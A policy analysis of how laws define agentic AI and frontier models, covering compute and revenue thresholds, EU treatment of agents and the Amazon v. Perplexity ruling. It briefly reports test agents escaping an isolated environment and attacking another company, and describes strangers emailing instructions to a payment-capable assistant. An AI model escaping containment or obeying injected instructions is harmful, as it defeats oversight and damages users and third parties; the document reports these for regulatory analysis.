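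Britain's data protection regulator acknowledges that British law has no formal definition of agentic AI. It describes such systems as language models joined to other tools, able to "plan, reason, take actions and learn". The Australian state of New South Wales goes further and describes an agent as software that "adapts continuously through learning". Most deployed agents run on a model whose parameters no longer change, and they retain information only because a program adds saved text to the model's input. A company could therefore argue that its product doesn't learn and so is not an agent.

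Other bodies define agentic AI by the number of agents. A February 2026 report from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, distinguishes "AI agents" from "agentic AI", a term it generally uses for several agents working together. A European Commission report also describes agentic AI as a multi-agent system. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's own proposal for California required "multiple coordinated AI agents", so it would have excluded a single agent with access to a bank account.

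### The execution loop

*Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compares eleven frameworks, including these British, Australian and European definitions, with technical descriptions from six AI developers. Osmond and Jego found none of the eleven precise enough. They think the most widespread error is describing software in human terms, as something that reasons and makes judgements. They also object that several frameworks treat autonomy as a matter of degree. The EU's AI Act, which does not define agents separately, and a US government risk framework both refer to "varying levels of autonomy". Osmond and Jego think this puts a chatbot and an agent that spends money on one scale, though the two are built differently.

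The difference, they argue, is a loop in the software around the model:

1. The model produces text that requests an action, such as a search or a payment.
2. The surrounding program reads that text as a command and carries it out.
3. The program adds the result to the text the model is working from.
4. The cycle repeats until the task is finished or another stopping condition applies.

On this account, autonomy means that no person has to confirm the action between the first step and the second. An older, smaller model that runs in a loop and can change a database therefore has far more agency than a leading model that only writes text, which has none. Osmond and Jego propose that regulators examine the permissions that developers grant, the instructions they write and the barriers they build around the loop. This is practical because an inspector can read a list of permissions more easily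 than judge whether software "reasons".

Their own definition does not follow it closely. They propose to define an agentic AI system as an autonomous system that perceives its context, plans and takes several steps to pursue set goals, and uses tools, external systems and other agents. It works "with minimal human intervention once objectives are set", adapts to human feedback and operates "within prescribed instructions and guardrails".

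This wording omits the loop, and "minimal" is a matter of degree. The last phrase also makes obedience part of the definition, which repeats the mistake in Warner's draft. Davis Wright Tremaine recounts that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment, and about 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Those agents were not operating within their guardrails, so the definition, read literally, would not count them as agentic.

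The survey's assessment of Singapore also relies on a general AI framework from 2020 and omits the one the country had issued specifically for agents in January 2026 (University of Hong Kong, *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines*, 2026).

The loop is still a useful test for whether software can act at all, but it does not settle questions of degree. A developer can make the loop pause before every action, only before payments, or never. A chatbot that runs three searches before answering uses the same loop as a shopping agent, but it can only read information and cannot spend money as the shopping agent can.

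### Grading agents

Some researchers would grade agents instead of setting a single threshold. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) set out five levels based on the user's role, from operator, who directs the work, through collaborator, consultant and approver, to observer, who only watches. The paper treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a developer could give a very capable model little freedom.

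*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades agents on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (how far an agent can affect its surroundings), goal complexity, and generality (the range of tasks it can handle). A program that trades shares could score high on autonomy and efficacy but low on generality. A legislator could use such a profile to require payment controls for that program without imposing rules written for general-purpose assistants.

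Grades still require drawing a line, because somebody has to decide at which level a duty begins. Osmond and Jego warn that if regulators reserve the word "agentic" for the top two levels of one five-level scale, they exempt level-three agents, which can already plan and carry out several actions with tools. A law could combine the two approaches, using the loop to decide whether something is an agent and a grade to decide which duties its provider has.

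China's guidelines classify an agent's actions rather than the agent itself. According to Geopolitechs, they distinguish decisions that a person must make, those that a user may delegate, and those that an agent may make alone, with the user always keeping the final say. This works well for mixed products because the same assistant can search without approval but must ask before making a payment.

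### Four products, three definitions

The table applies three of the definitions, read literally, to four imaginary products. The chatbot searches the web and answers questions but has no access to anyone's accounts. The coding assistant works on the programmer's own computer and needs approval for every change or command. The shopping assistant receives a budget, then chooses running shoes and pays for them through the user's account on a very large shopping site. The script contains no AI and reorders the same coffee from the same site each month.

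| Product | E-SIGN Act (2000) | AI AGENT Act (June draft) | SB 1106 (July text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with search | Arguably, but it makes no contracts | Probably not | Arguably, if searching counts as acting |
| Coding assistant with approval | No, if a person reviews every step | No | Unclear |
| Shopping assistant | Yes | Yes, with proper permission | Yes |
| Scheduled script | Yes | Perhaps | No |

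Only the shopping assistant is clearly an agent under all three definitions. Whether the coffee script is one depends on which element a definition uses. The script meets the E-SIGN Act's definition because it acts with nobody present, but it falls outside California's because it plans nothing. Warner's draft covers it if "software-based agent" means any software that represents a user.

The coding assistant is also difficult to classify because California's text refers to what a system "can" do. If the programmer can switch off the approvals, the assistant presumably has the ability to act without waiting for consent even while they are on. A test based on ability would then always cover the assistant, while a test based on use would cover it only after the programmer switched the approvals off.

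### Any, material and predominant autonomy

The three tests for chance in gambling law suggest three ways to decide how much autonomy makes an AI system an agent. This is an analogy, not a description of existing law.

Under an "any autonomy" test, a program would count as an agent if it took even one action without review. The E-SIGN Act comes close to this test, since it covers programs that act without review "in whole or in part". The test is simple to apply, but it covers the script and probably the chatbot, just as the any-chance test covers Scrabble.

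Under a "material autonomy" test, a system would count as an agent if its unreviewed actions matter substantially, for example because they spend money or delete files. The shopping assistant would qualify, but the chatbot would not. The script would also qualify if an automatic purchase is enough, even though it never chooses anything. As in gambling law, judges would disagree about what is material. Legislators could reduce the disagreement by listing the actions that count, but they would have to update the list.

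"Predominant autonomy" would require the software to determine more of the outcome than the user does. Definitions that refer to "minimal human intervention" tend toward this standard. The shopping assistant is hard to place because the user set the goal and the budget, while the software chose the shoes. The coding assistant becomes hard to place when the programmer starts approving commands without reading them, because the programmer still formally controls every step but the software decides nearly everything.

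The analogy with gambling fails because the contributions of user and agent can't be measured in the same way as skill and chance. Skill and chance both affect a game's result, and researchers can estimate their influence from the records of many players. A user's goal and an agent's method are different kinds of contribution, and no statistic like a win rate can show which was larger. An agent's autonomy can also change mid-task when the user alters a setting, while the rules of a game normally stay fixed until it ends.

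An agent's degree of autonomy is also a poor measure of the harm it could do. An agent that makes a thousand unreviewed searches may do no damage, while one that asks permission for everything except a single bank transfer could empty an account. Of the three versions, the material test best accounts for this because it depends on what the unreviewed action does. It also best fits the purpose of the category, since the duties to keep records and allow revocation matter most for actions that are harmful or hard to undo.

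## The case for numerical thresholds: computing power and company size

The main attraction of a numerical threshold is that it leaves little room for dispute. Judges could argue for years about which of an agent's actions are material, but they can quickly settle whether 4.8 × 10^25 operations is more than 10^26. Three American states and the European Union now use the amount of computing that went into a model to decide whether its developer owes special safety duties.

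Developers can tell beforehand whether they will cross a computing threshold, because they have to plan and pay for the computing before training begins. By contrast, the businesses behind the Pennsylvania Skill machine waited twelve years for a final answer on how the law classified it. An official can check the computing figure from a few company records without deciding what the model is or does. Small firms are also unlikely to cross the threshold by accident. A developer renting 25,000 chips that each average 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 116 days to reach 10^26 operations, at a cost of roughly $139 million if each chip rents for $2 an hour.

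California's frontier AI law requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and to aim for ones that are simple, that developers can apply early, and that outsiders can verify. Developers can't apply a capability test early, because nobody can test a model before it exists.

A number that is easy to check is only useful if it tracks the danger. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, calls training compute a useful proxy for capability. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues more cautiously that the number should work as a filter that picks out models for notification and testing, and that the test results should then inform which precautions a developer takes. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because nobody is then obliged to examine it.

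### The American statutes

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one that can serve many uses) trained with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

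The count includes computing used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, two kinds of further training that developers apply to a model after the main run. Under the law, the developer itself must also have used, or intend to use, that much computing. On the natural reading, a start-up that makes small adjustments to somebody else's enormous model does not become a frontier developer.

The revenue threshold is meant to reserve the heaviest duties for companies that can afford them. It includes affiliates' revenue, so a laboratory inside a large technology group still counts as "large" even if it has few sales of its own. But it measures last year's sales, so a new company with billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet to sell could train a frontier model without counting as "large".

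The table is based mainly on Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a guide to the law.

| Duty under SB 53 | Who owes it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework every year | Large frontier developers | Catastrophic risk from their frontier models |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use | Large frontier developers | Their frontier models |
| Publish a transparency report before release | All frontier developers | Each frontier model |
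| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | All frontier developers | Incidents involving their frontier models |
| Do not punish whistleblowers | All frontier developers | Mainly warnings about catastrophic risk |

The law addresses catastrophic risk from frontier models, meaning harm on the scale of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A company that breaks the rules can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

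A company becomes a frontier developer by training one model above the computing threshold, and it presumably remains one, since the definition says "has trained". But almost all of its duties as a frontier developer concern frontier models. If it later releases a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, it does not have to produce a transparency report for that model or report losing control of it, even if the model is more capable than the one that crossed the threshold.

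New York's RAISE Act originally covered developers that spent at least $100 million on computing. It also covered distilled models, which learn from a larger model's outputs. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Illinois's SB 315 and the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the US House of Representatives, also match California's language.

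AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarises all three state laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The laws share a definition, but the duties they impose are not identical. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to CSIS's comparison of frontier AI rules, *Toward a Federal Framework*.

Congress has not passed any of its proposals. In November members outlined two more, a revised FRONTIER Act and a SAFE AI Act, but *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) said the prospects for federal legislation within a few months looked grim.

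### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

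Developers can try to rebut the presumption by showing that their model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its capabilities and number of business users. The threshold is therefore an initial test that officials can override in either direction, which is close to what *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends. California's definition allows neither rebuttal nor designation. The European category has no revenue threshold, so a small company with one very large model has the same basic duties as a large technology company.

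This flexibility reduces the certainty that made a number attractive. A developer at 2 × 10^25 knows that it must notify the Commission but not whether its arguments will succeed, and a developer at 8 × 10^24 cannot be sure that the Commission will leave it alone.

### Working out the number

Engineers estimate training compute with a short formula:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on, each about as long as a short word. To make a prediction for each token, the computer does roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and the formula counts only these active ones.

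Take a model with 200 billion active parameters that trains on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25

This model's training compute is nearly five times the European threshold and less than half the American one. A model of the same design would cross the European threshold after training on about 8.3 trillion tokens and the American one after about 83 trillion. Later training also counts, so a reinforcement learning stage of more than 5.2 × 10^25 operations would make this model a frontier model in California.

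The formula leaves less room for dispute than words like "material" or "minimal", but it still leaves some. California's definition does not specify whether to count the computing used to generate some of the training text with another model. It also counts all operations equally, although chips can perform them about twice as fast on less precise numbers.

The second point matters most to outsiders, who don't have the company's records and must estimate total computation from the number of chips, how long they ran and how fast they probably worked. If they guess wrong about numerical precision, their estimate can be off by a factor of two.

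### How efficiency moves the line

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed models evaluated on different tests on a single capability scale and estimated that training became about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, developers could match a model that needed 10^26 operations with about a sixth as many a year later and about a thirty-sixth as many after two years.

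Estimates of this kind are uncertain, so the table also shows a slower and a faster rate.

| Time since a model needed 10^26 FLOP | If efficiency triples yearly | If it rises sixfold | If it rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Two years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 |

After two years at the sixfold rate, a developer could match the original model without reaching even the European threshold. At the threefold rate, the new model would still be just above that threshold. In every case, a model with the same abilities, including any dangerous ones, would have dropped out of the American category well before then.

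A fixed threshold can also cover too many models, because developers spend more on computing every year. Maldonado traces the 10^26 figure to a 2023 executive order from President Biden, issued when no model on the market had reached it. Grok 3 was the first to reach it, in February 2025. She cites Epoch AI's projections that roughly 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the lower European threshold by the end of 2028.

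Maldonado concludes that a threshold meant for a handful of models will soon cover a couple of hundred. This is a flaw only if the law is meant to target models for being at the frontier. If a model is dangerous because it can help someone make a biological weapon, it remains dangerous when 200 others can do the same. On this view, the models that fall below the threshold are a much greater concern than the number above it.

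Training compute is also a poor measure of what happens after training. Some newer models use a lot of computing power for each answer, which does not count towards either threshold. The thresholds also don't reflect the permissions that a developer grants, which Osmond and Jego want regulators to examine.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic supplied the clearest evidence so far that the American threshold is in the wrong place. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The next day backslashN noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, that many of them used "considerably less" and that the figure includes reinforcement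 learning and other later training.

Vladimir Nesov, replying to the post, guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, are above the threshold. If he is right about even one of them, Anthropic is a frontier developer and has to publish a safety framework. But SB 53 would still not require transparency reports for most of the models Anthropic released in 2026, or incident reports if something went wrong with them. Anthropic can publish the same information voluntarily, but the point of a statute is to avoid relying on voluntary disclosure.

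The disclosure also weakens the claim that compute is easy to check. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. Nesov had estimated the compute for the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26. An error of that size would put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. Inspectors with access to the training records could settle the question quickly, but journalists, rival firms and academics could not. Forecasts of how many models will cross 10^26 may also be too high, since forecasters usually have to rely on public estimates.

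### Measuring capability instead

Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, define frontier models by the capabilities that matter for catastrophic risk and update the definition regularly. The definition would then cover a model that could carry out a serious cyberattack, regardless of how much computing power it took to train.

This is the functional approach again, with its usual difficulty of measurement. A test result depends on how much computing the tester lets the model use. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that raising this limit for an agent changes its measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve and even how fast the frontier appears to move. Two testers using different limits could therefore classify the same model differently. Regulators would have to fix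 a limit for the test, which is another numerical threshold, and developers would learn the result only after paying for the training.

A further weakness of definitions that compare models with each other is that an unchanged model can leave the category because a competitor released a better one. The EU's term "high-impact capabilities", for example, refers to abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

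*Loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, might offer a compromise. Developers can measure it during training, and it reflects efficiency gains that a FLOP count misses. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code, so two models with the same loss could have very different abilities. Both men were writing about voluntary limits, and a legal definition would also require everyone to measure loss on the same text.

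### Letting somebody move the line

A legislature can keep a numerical threshold and let an agency update it. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to amend its threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, without a new law. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required a state agency to update its definition every year by regulation, but the governor vetoed it. An early version of SB 53 let the attorney general redefine "large developer", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law did not.

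The objection to letting an agency change the threshold is partly democratic, since whoever changes it decides which companies face penalties. It is also practical, because a developer plans a large training run many months ahead and cannot be sure of its status early if the number might change in the meantime. Advance notice would help, but the threshold would become more outdated during the notice period.

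An agency would also need to know whether to raise or lower the threshold. If the aim is to regulate only a handful of leading models, the threshold has to rise as companies spend more. Epoch AI writes that under a compute-based rule, regulators must either cope with many models or raise the threshold over time. The threshold has to fall, however, if the aim is to keep covering models of a given ability. Choosing between these aims is a political decision rather than a technical one, and legislators have mostly avoided it.

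Kumar and Manning examined a threshold that adjusts automatically, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the computing power used in the largest training run to date. This would keep the number of covered models fairly stable. But it commits the law to defining "frontier" relative to other models, and developers can apply it only if they know how much computing power their competitors used, which Anthropic's disclosure suggests they often don't.

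California settled for a yearly review of its definitions. The Department of Technology must send its first recommendations by 1 January 2027 and align them with any federal definition that suits the law's purposes. Only the legislature can change the definitions, which keeps elected politicians in charge and gives companies plenty of warning, but the process is slow. At the sixfold rate, the computing needed for a given capability falls by more than four-fifths between reviews, and the legislature may then take months to act or may ignore the advice.

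Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 on 7 December, without waiting for the first report. Among many other changes, the bill would lower California's threshold to 10^25. Mowshowitz (2026) supports the bill in *RTFB*. Our example model, at 4.8 × 10^25, would then be a frontier model on both sides of the Atlantic, but a tenfold cut offsets only about fifteen months of progress at the sixfold rate.

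### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggested going further and regulating companies instead of trying to identify dangerous models. The rules could apply to companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research and development. They argue that much of the risk depends on how a company behaves across all its work, including how it secures its models, tests them and uses them internally before release.

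Anthropic's disclosure strengthens the case for thresholds based on company spending. A company that spends heavily on research can produce leading models from training runs of modest size, so a threshold on total spending could cover it when a threshold on the computing power of a single run would not. Spending is also fairly easy to audit. There are far fewer frontier companies than frontier models, so a regulator could know each company well.

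The approach also suits the danger of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California's announcement of recommendations for new laws, proposes a power to cap it. Such self-improvement would happen inside a company, possibly over several generations of models, so a duty triggered by the computing power used to train one model might take effect too late.

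A proposed ballot initiative shows what a company test could look like in detail. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* lists several measures of size:

- a market valuation above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of the business
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development
- more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products
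- training that exceeds 10^26 FLOP, or a figure that a commission sets later
- more than 500 employees working on AI

Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to Hashim and colleagues. That is 130 times the first figure, $10 billion. The list would also cover well-funded start-ups that fall below SB 53's revenue threshold, because it counts money raised as well as revenue.

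But size is a poor guide to danger. A film-streaming service could spend $500 million a year on software that recommends films. The initiative therefore also required that the company control AI systems of frontier capability. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a similar proposal in which a new state commission would define that level of capability. The capability requirement excludes the streaming service, but it brings back the problem of testing and lets a regulator change the threshold.

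Small companies are the harder problem, because a test based on company size would miss any that built a dangerous model. The legislature accepted in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk. Rising efficiency makes that more likely because it lowers the price of any given ability. Newsom's advisers would set baseline standards for all AI companies, which would cover small developers but also impose costs on thousands of firms whose products threaten nobody.

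SB 53 already uses both kinds of threshold, but a developer must have a safety framework only if it exceeds both the compute threshold and the revenue threshold. If exceeding either one were enough, each test would make up for the other's gaps. The law would cover a wealthy company with efficient training methods and a start-up with one enormous model. It would also cover the streaming service, unless legislators raised the revenue threshold or counted only revenue from AI.

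## The case for applying existing law without a new category

Legislators could avoid arguments about definitions and thresholds by relying on existing law. Supporters of this approach can point to how quickly the new categories have become outdated. Some leading models already fall below California's 2025 computing threshold, and legislators rewrote SB 1106's definition of an agent before anyone had to comply with it.

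Supporters also argue that general law, including fraud law, already covers most of what agents do, and that a company can't blame the software for what it did if agents have no special legal status. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), Spain's data protection authority confirmed in February 2026 that a company that deploys an agent and decides why the agent uses personal data remains responsible for that use, however autonomous the software is. The Dutch authority gave a similar warning the same month.

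The Spanish guidance also shows that a regulator can write rules for agents before legislators define what an agent is. The data protection authority advises against letting an agent combine reading untrusted input, handling sensitive data and taking actions that affect people without human oversight. An assistant that reads incoming email, knows its user's bank details and makes payments by itself would combine all three, and a stranger could email it instructions. The authority based its advice on the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, which does not mention agents.

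### The European Union's treatment of agents

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that agents are "not a separate category of AI" because two existing definitions cover them. An *AI system* is a machine-based system that works with "varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as decisions, that can influence its surroundings. A *general-purpose AI model* is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Most agents contain such a model, and the software around it makes the whole product an AI system. The company that trained the model and the company that built an agent on it can therefore both have duties. According to Nannini and colleagues, legislators deliberately left agents out because they wanted a definition they would not have to keep updating.

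The Act prohibits AI systems from manipulating people harmfully or exploiting their vulnerabilities. Since 2 August 2026, transparency rules have also applied to agents that deal with people or generate content. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

An agent's use determines whether it is high-risk. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk, while one that summarises meeting notes is not, even if both run on the same technology. This suits the law's purpose, because a rejected applicant suffers the same harm however many steps the software took.

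The EU has still had to draw lines, though in different places. The coffee script in our earlier example contains no AI, so it is probably not an AI system. The boundary of the high-risk category has caused more trouble. *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on that boundary and published a draft, which is not strictly binding, on 19 May. Classification is especially hard for companies that sell general-purpose agents, because they may not know whether a customer will use one to screen job applicants. Nannini and colleagues advise these companies either to prohibit such uses by contract and block them technically, or to design for the strictest rules that a foreseeable use would trigger.

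The autonomy or tool use of the model underlying an agent can also be decisive when the European Commission considers whether to designate that model as a systemic risk. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary", so it may still decide that they need more specific treatment.

### Starting with what the agent does

Nannini and colleagues advise developers to list everything an agent can do to the outside world, the data it touches, the systems it connects to and the people it can affect. They call this the developer's foundational task, although it is tenth of their twelve steps. Developers then use the list to identify which laws to check.

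| What the agent does | EU law to check |
|---|---|
| Uses names, addresses or order histories | GDPR |
| Reads a user's email | GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive |
| Uses data from a smart thermostat | Data Act |
| Publishes reviews on a platform | Digital Services Act |
| Runs as downloadable software with a network connection | Cyber Resilience Act |
| Suggests diagnoses from patients' notes | Medical device rules and the AI Act's high-risk rules |

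Osmond and Jego also wanted regulators to examine an agent's permissions, but mainly to decide whether software counts as agentic. Here the list makes that question unnecessary. If a developer lets a shopping assistant post reviews of the shoes it buys, the developer has to check the Digital Services Act, but nobody has to decide whether the assistant has become more of an agent.

The disadvantage of relying on existing law is that many laws may apply at once. Nannini and colleagues count at least ten EU instruments that may apply alongside the AI Act. If a healthcare agent exposes patients' data, for example, its operator may have to warn one authority within 24 hours under cybersecurity law and report to another within 72 hours under the GDPR. A small developer might well prefer a single statute on agents, even if its definition were imperfect.

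### Agents that change after approval

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must have it assessed or, for many uses, assess it internally. A "substantial modification" that the first assessment did not anticipate can require a new assessment. This rule suits ordinary software, which changes when somebody installs an update, but an agent can change gradually as it accumulates memories or finds new ways to combine its tools.

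Nannini and colleagues think that some changes raise no legal problem. For example, an agent may choose among documented tools if the provider tested and assessed that behaviour in advance. Continued training on users' data after release might count as a substantial modification. The hardest case is unplanned behavioural drift. They conclude that a provider who can't trace this drift in a high-risk agent can't currently place the agent on the EU market, because the provider can't show that the agent still behaves as it did when assessed.

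A provider cannot realistically test every sequence of actions in advance. An agent that chooses among 20 tools at each of six steps has 20^6, or 64 million, possible sequences. The provider would instead have to regularly record the agent's tools, memory and settings, and compare its behaviour with the original assessment.

This strict result comes from a law that never defines an agent, which supports the claim that general law can cover new products. But it is the researchers' interpretation, not a regulator's ruling. They also present it as the current legal position, although the Commission's timetable does not apply the high-risk requirements until December 2027 at the earliest. And they acknowledge that the EU's product rules assume separate modifications, such as software updates, and are poorly suited to continuous change. A provider can know that it must control drift and still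 have no agreed method for doing so.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

In the United States, a dispute over shopping agents tested a hacking statute from 1986. Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, which has an optional agent, the Assistant. Suppose a user asks it to find a product on Amazon:

1. The Assistant takes screenshots of what the user's browser displays.
2. It sends them to Perplexity's servers.
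3. The servers return instructions for navigating the site.
4. The Assistant follows them in the user's browser, which exchanges data with Amazon.

The law firm Ropes & Gray stresses that Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. Before Perplexity released its browser, Amazon had told it that its AI products were not welcome in the store. Perplexity declined to use a "user-agent string", a label that would have shown Amazon when an agent was active and let it block the agent.

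Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. On 9 March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction, which applies until the case is decided. The court found that Amazon had probably not authorised Perplexity's access, whatever Amazon's customers had permitted (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*). The injunction never took effect because the courts suspended it during the appeal (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026, *Who’s Really at the Keyboard?*).

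At a hearing in June, the appeal judges looked for an analogy. According to a news report on Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker said the 1986 law was "not really built" to consider AI and asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?"

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the injunction. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to agents (Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026)). Judge Milan Smith began with the statute's word for the offender, "whoever", which means a person or a company. However advanced the Assistant was, he wrote, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions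 on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026)). Under a 2021 Supreme Court decision, "access" means entering a computer system. The panel concluded that the user had entered Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity had not entered them by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

The judges had to distinguish two earlier cases involving Facebook. In one, a company violated the CFAA when its own systems caused messages to be sent on Facebook. In the other, a browser extension passively collected data that Facebook had already sent to users, and a court found that this was not access. The Assistant did more than the extension, but neither developer's servers contacted the website directly.

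The panel also resolved any ambiguity against criminal liability, as the intermediate Pennsylvania court had done with slot machines. If Perplexity had broken the law, its users might have committed a crime by helping it, and the judges doubted that Congress intended this. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) reports that the judges reached the same result under California law. That law defines access more broadly, to include causing input to a computer, but they still asked which person had done so. They found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and thought an injunction would limit consumers' choices.

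Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the Assistant "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block Perplexity and left the August ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)). The panel had sent the rest of the case back to the district court.

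### What the "tool" label settled

Because the Assistant was labelled a tool, it could not itself be the offender under the CFAA. EFF, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity in court, points out that the judges therefore did not need to answer Hinderaker's question about intent. They still had to decide whether the tool was Perplexity's or the user's, since the CFAA's word "whoever" can include a company, and a company can use a tool to break into a computer as easily as a person can. The panel attributed the access to the user because of how the data travelled.

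Two assistants could buy the same shoes from Amazon for the same customer, one through the browser on the customer's laptop and the other by logging in from its developer's data centre. Under the panel's reasoning, the first developer probably would not have accessed Amazon, but the second might have. Amazon would have much the same complaint about both. Cooley notes that the result could also change if the company exercised more control over its agent, and Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid direct connections to other companies' sites. The court did not define an agent, but it distinguished between products by a technical detail that has little bearing on harm.

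The panel tried to keep its ruling narrow, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It judged only who was likely to win on the evidence so far, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable under tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence and trespass. It also did not decide whether Amazon's refusal overrides a customer's permission (ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026)). The ruling concerned only access, so it does not settle who pays when an agent buys the wrong item.

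Users may have gained less protection than the result suggests. Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, according to a footnote. In comments published with McCarthy's analysis, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue the people who use the Assistant. Contract claims can succeed where CFAA claims fail. LinkedIn had failed to use the CFAA to stop a company called hiQ from collecting public data, but a court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction, according to Ropes & Gray.

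The case partly supports applying existing law. Nine months after the lawsuit was filed, an appeals court answered a new question using a statute that predates the web, concluding that the statute probably did not apply. That may be the right result for a law about hacking, but Amazon and its customers must still learn through individual lawsuits which other laws apply.

### Loot boxes as a consumer protection matter

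In 2020 a study for the European Parliament's consumer protection committee recommended a similar approach to loot boxes, treating them under consumer law instead of gambling law. GamesIndustry.biz's *Loot boxes should be a consumer protection matter not a gambling one* gives the legal reasons. The EU can harmonise consumer law but has no authority to regulate gambling across its members, whose rules differ. Nearly all national definitions of gambling also require a prize with monetary value, and players usually can't exchange loot box items for money. Belgium and the Netherlands had already tried applying gambling law to loot boxes, with results that depended on how each country defined gambling.

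Under consumer law, regulators don't have to decide what counts as a prize. The study recommended telling players about loot boxes before they download a game, disclosing the odds, offering refunds and improving parental controls. It also considered features that encourage repeated spending, which can cause harm whether or not players can resell the contents. But it reported that experts doubted how well some of these measures would work, and recommended testing them.

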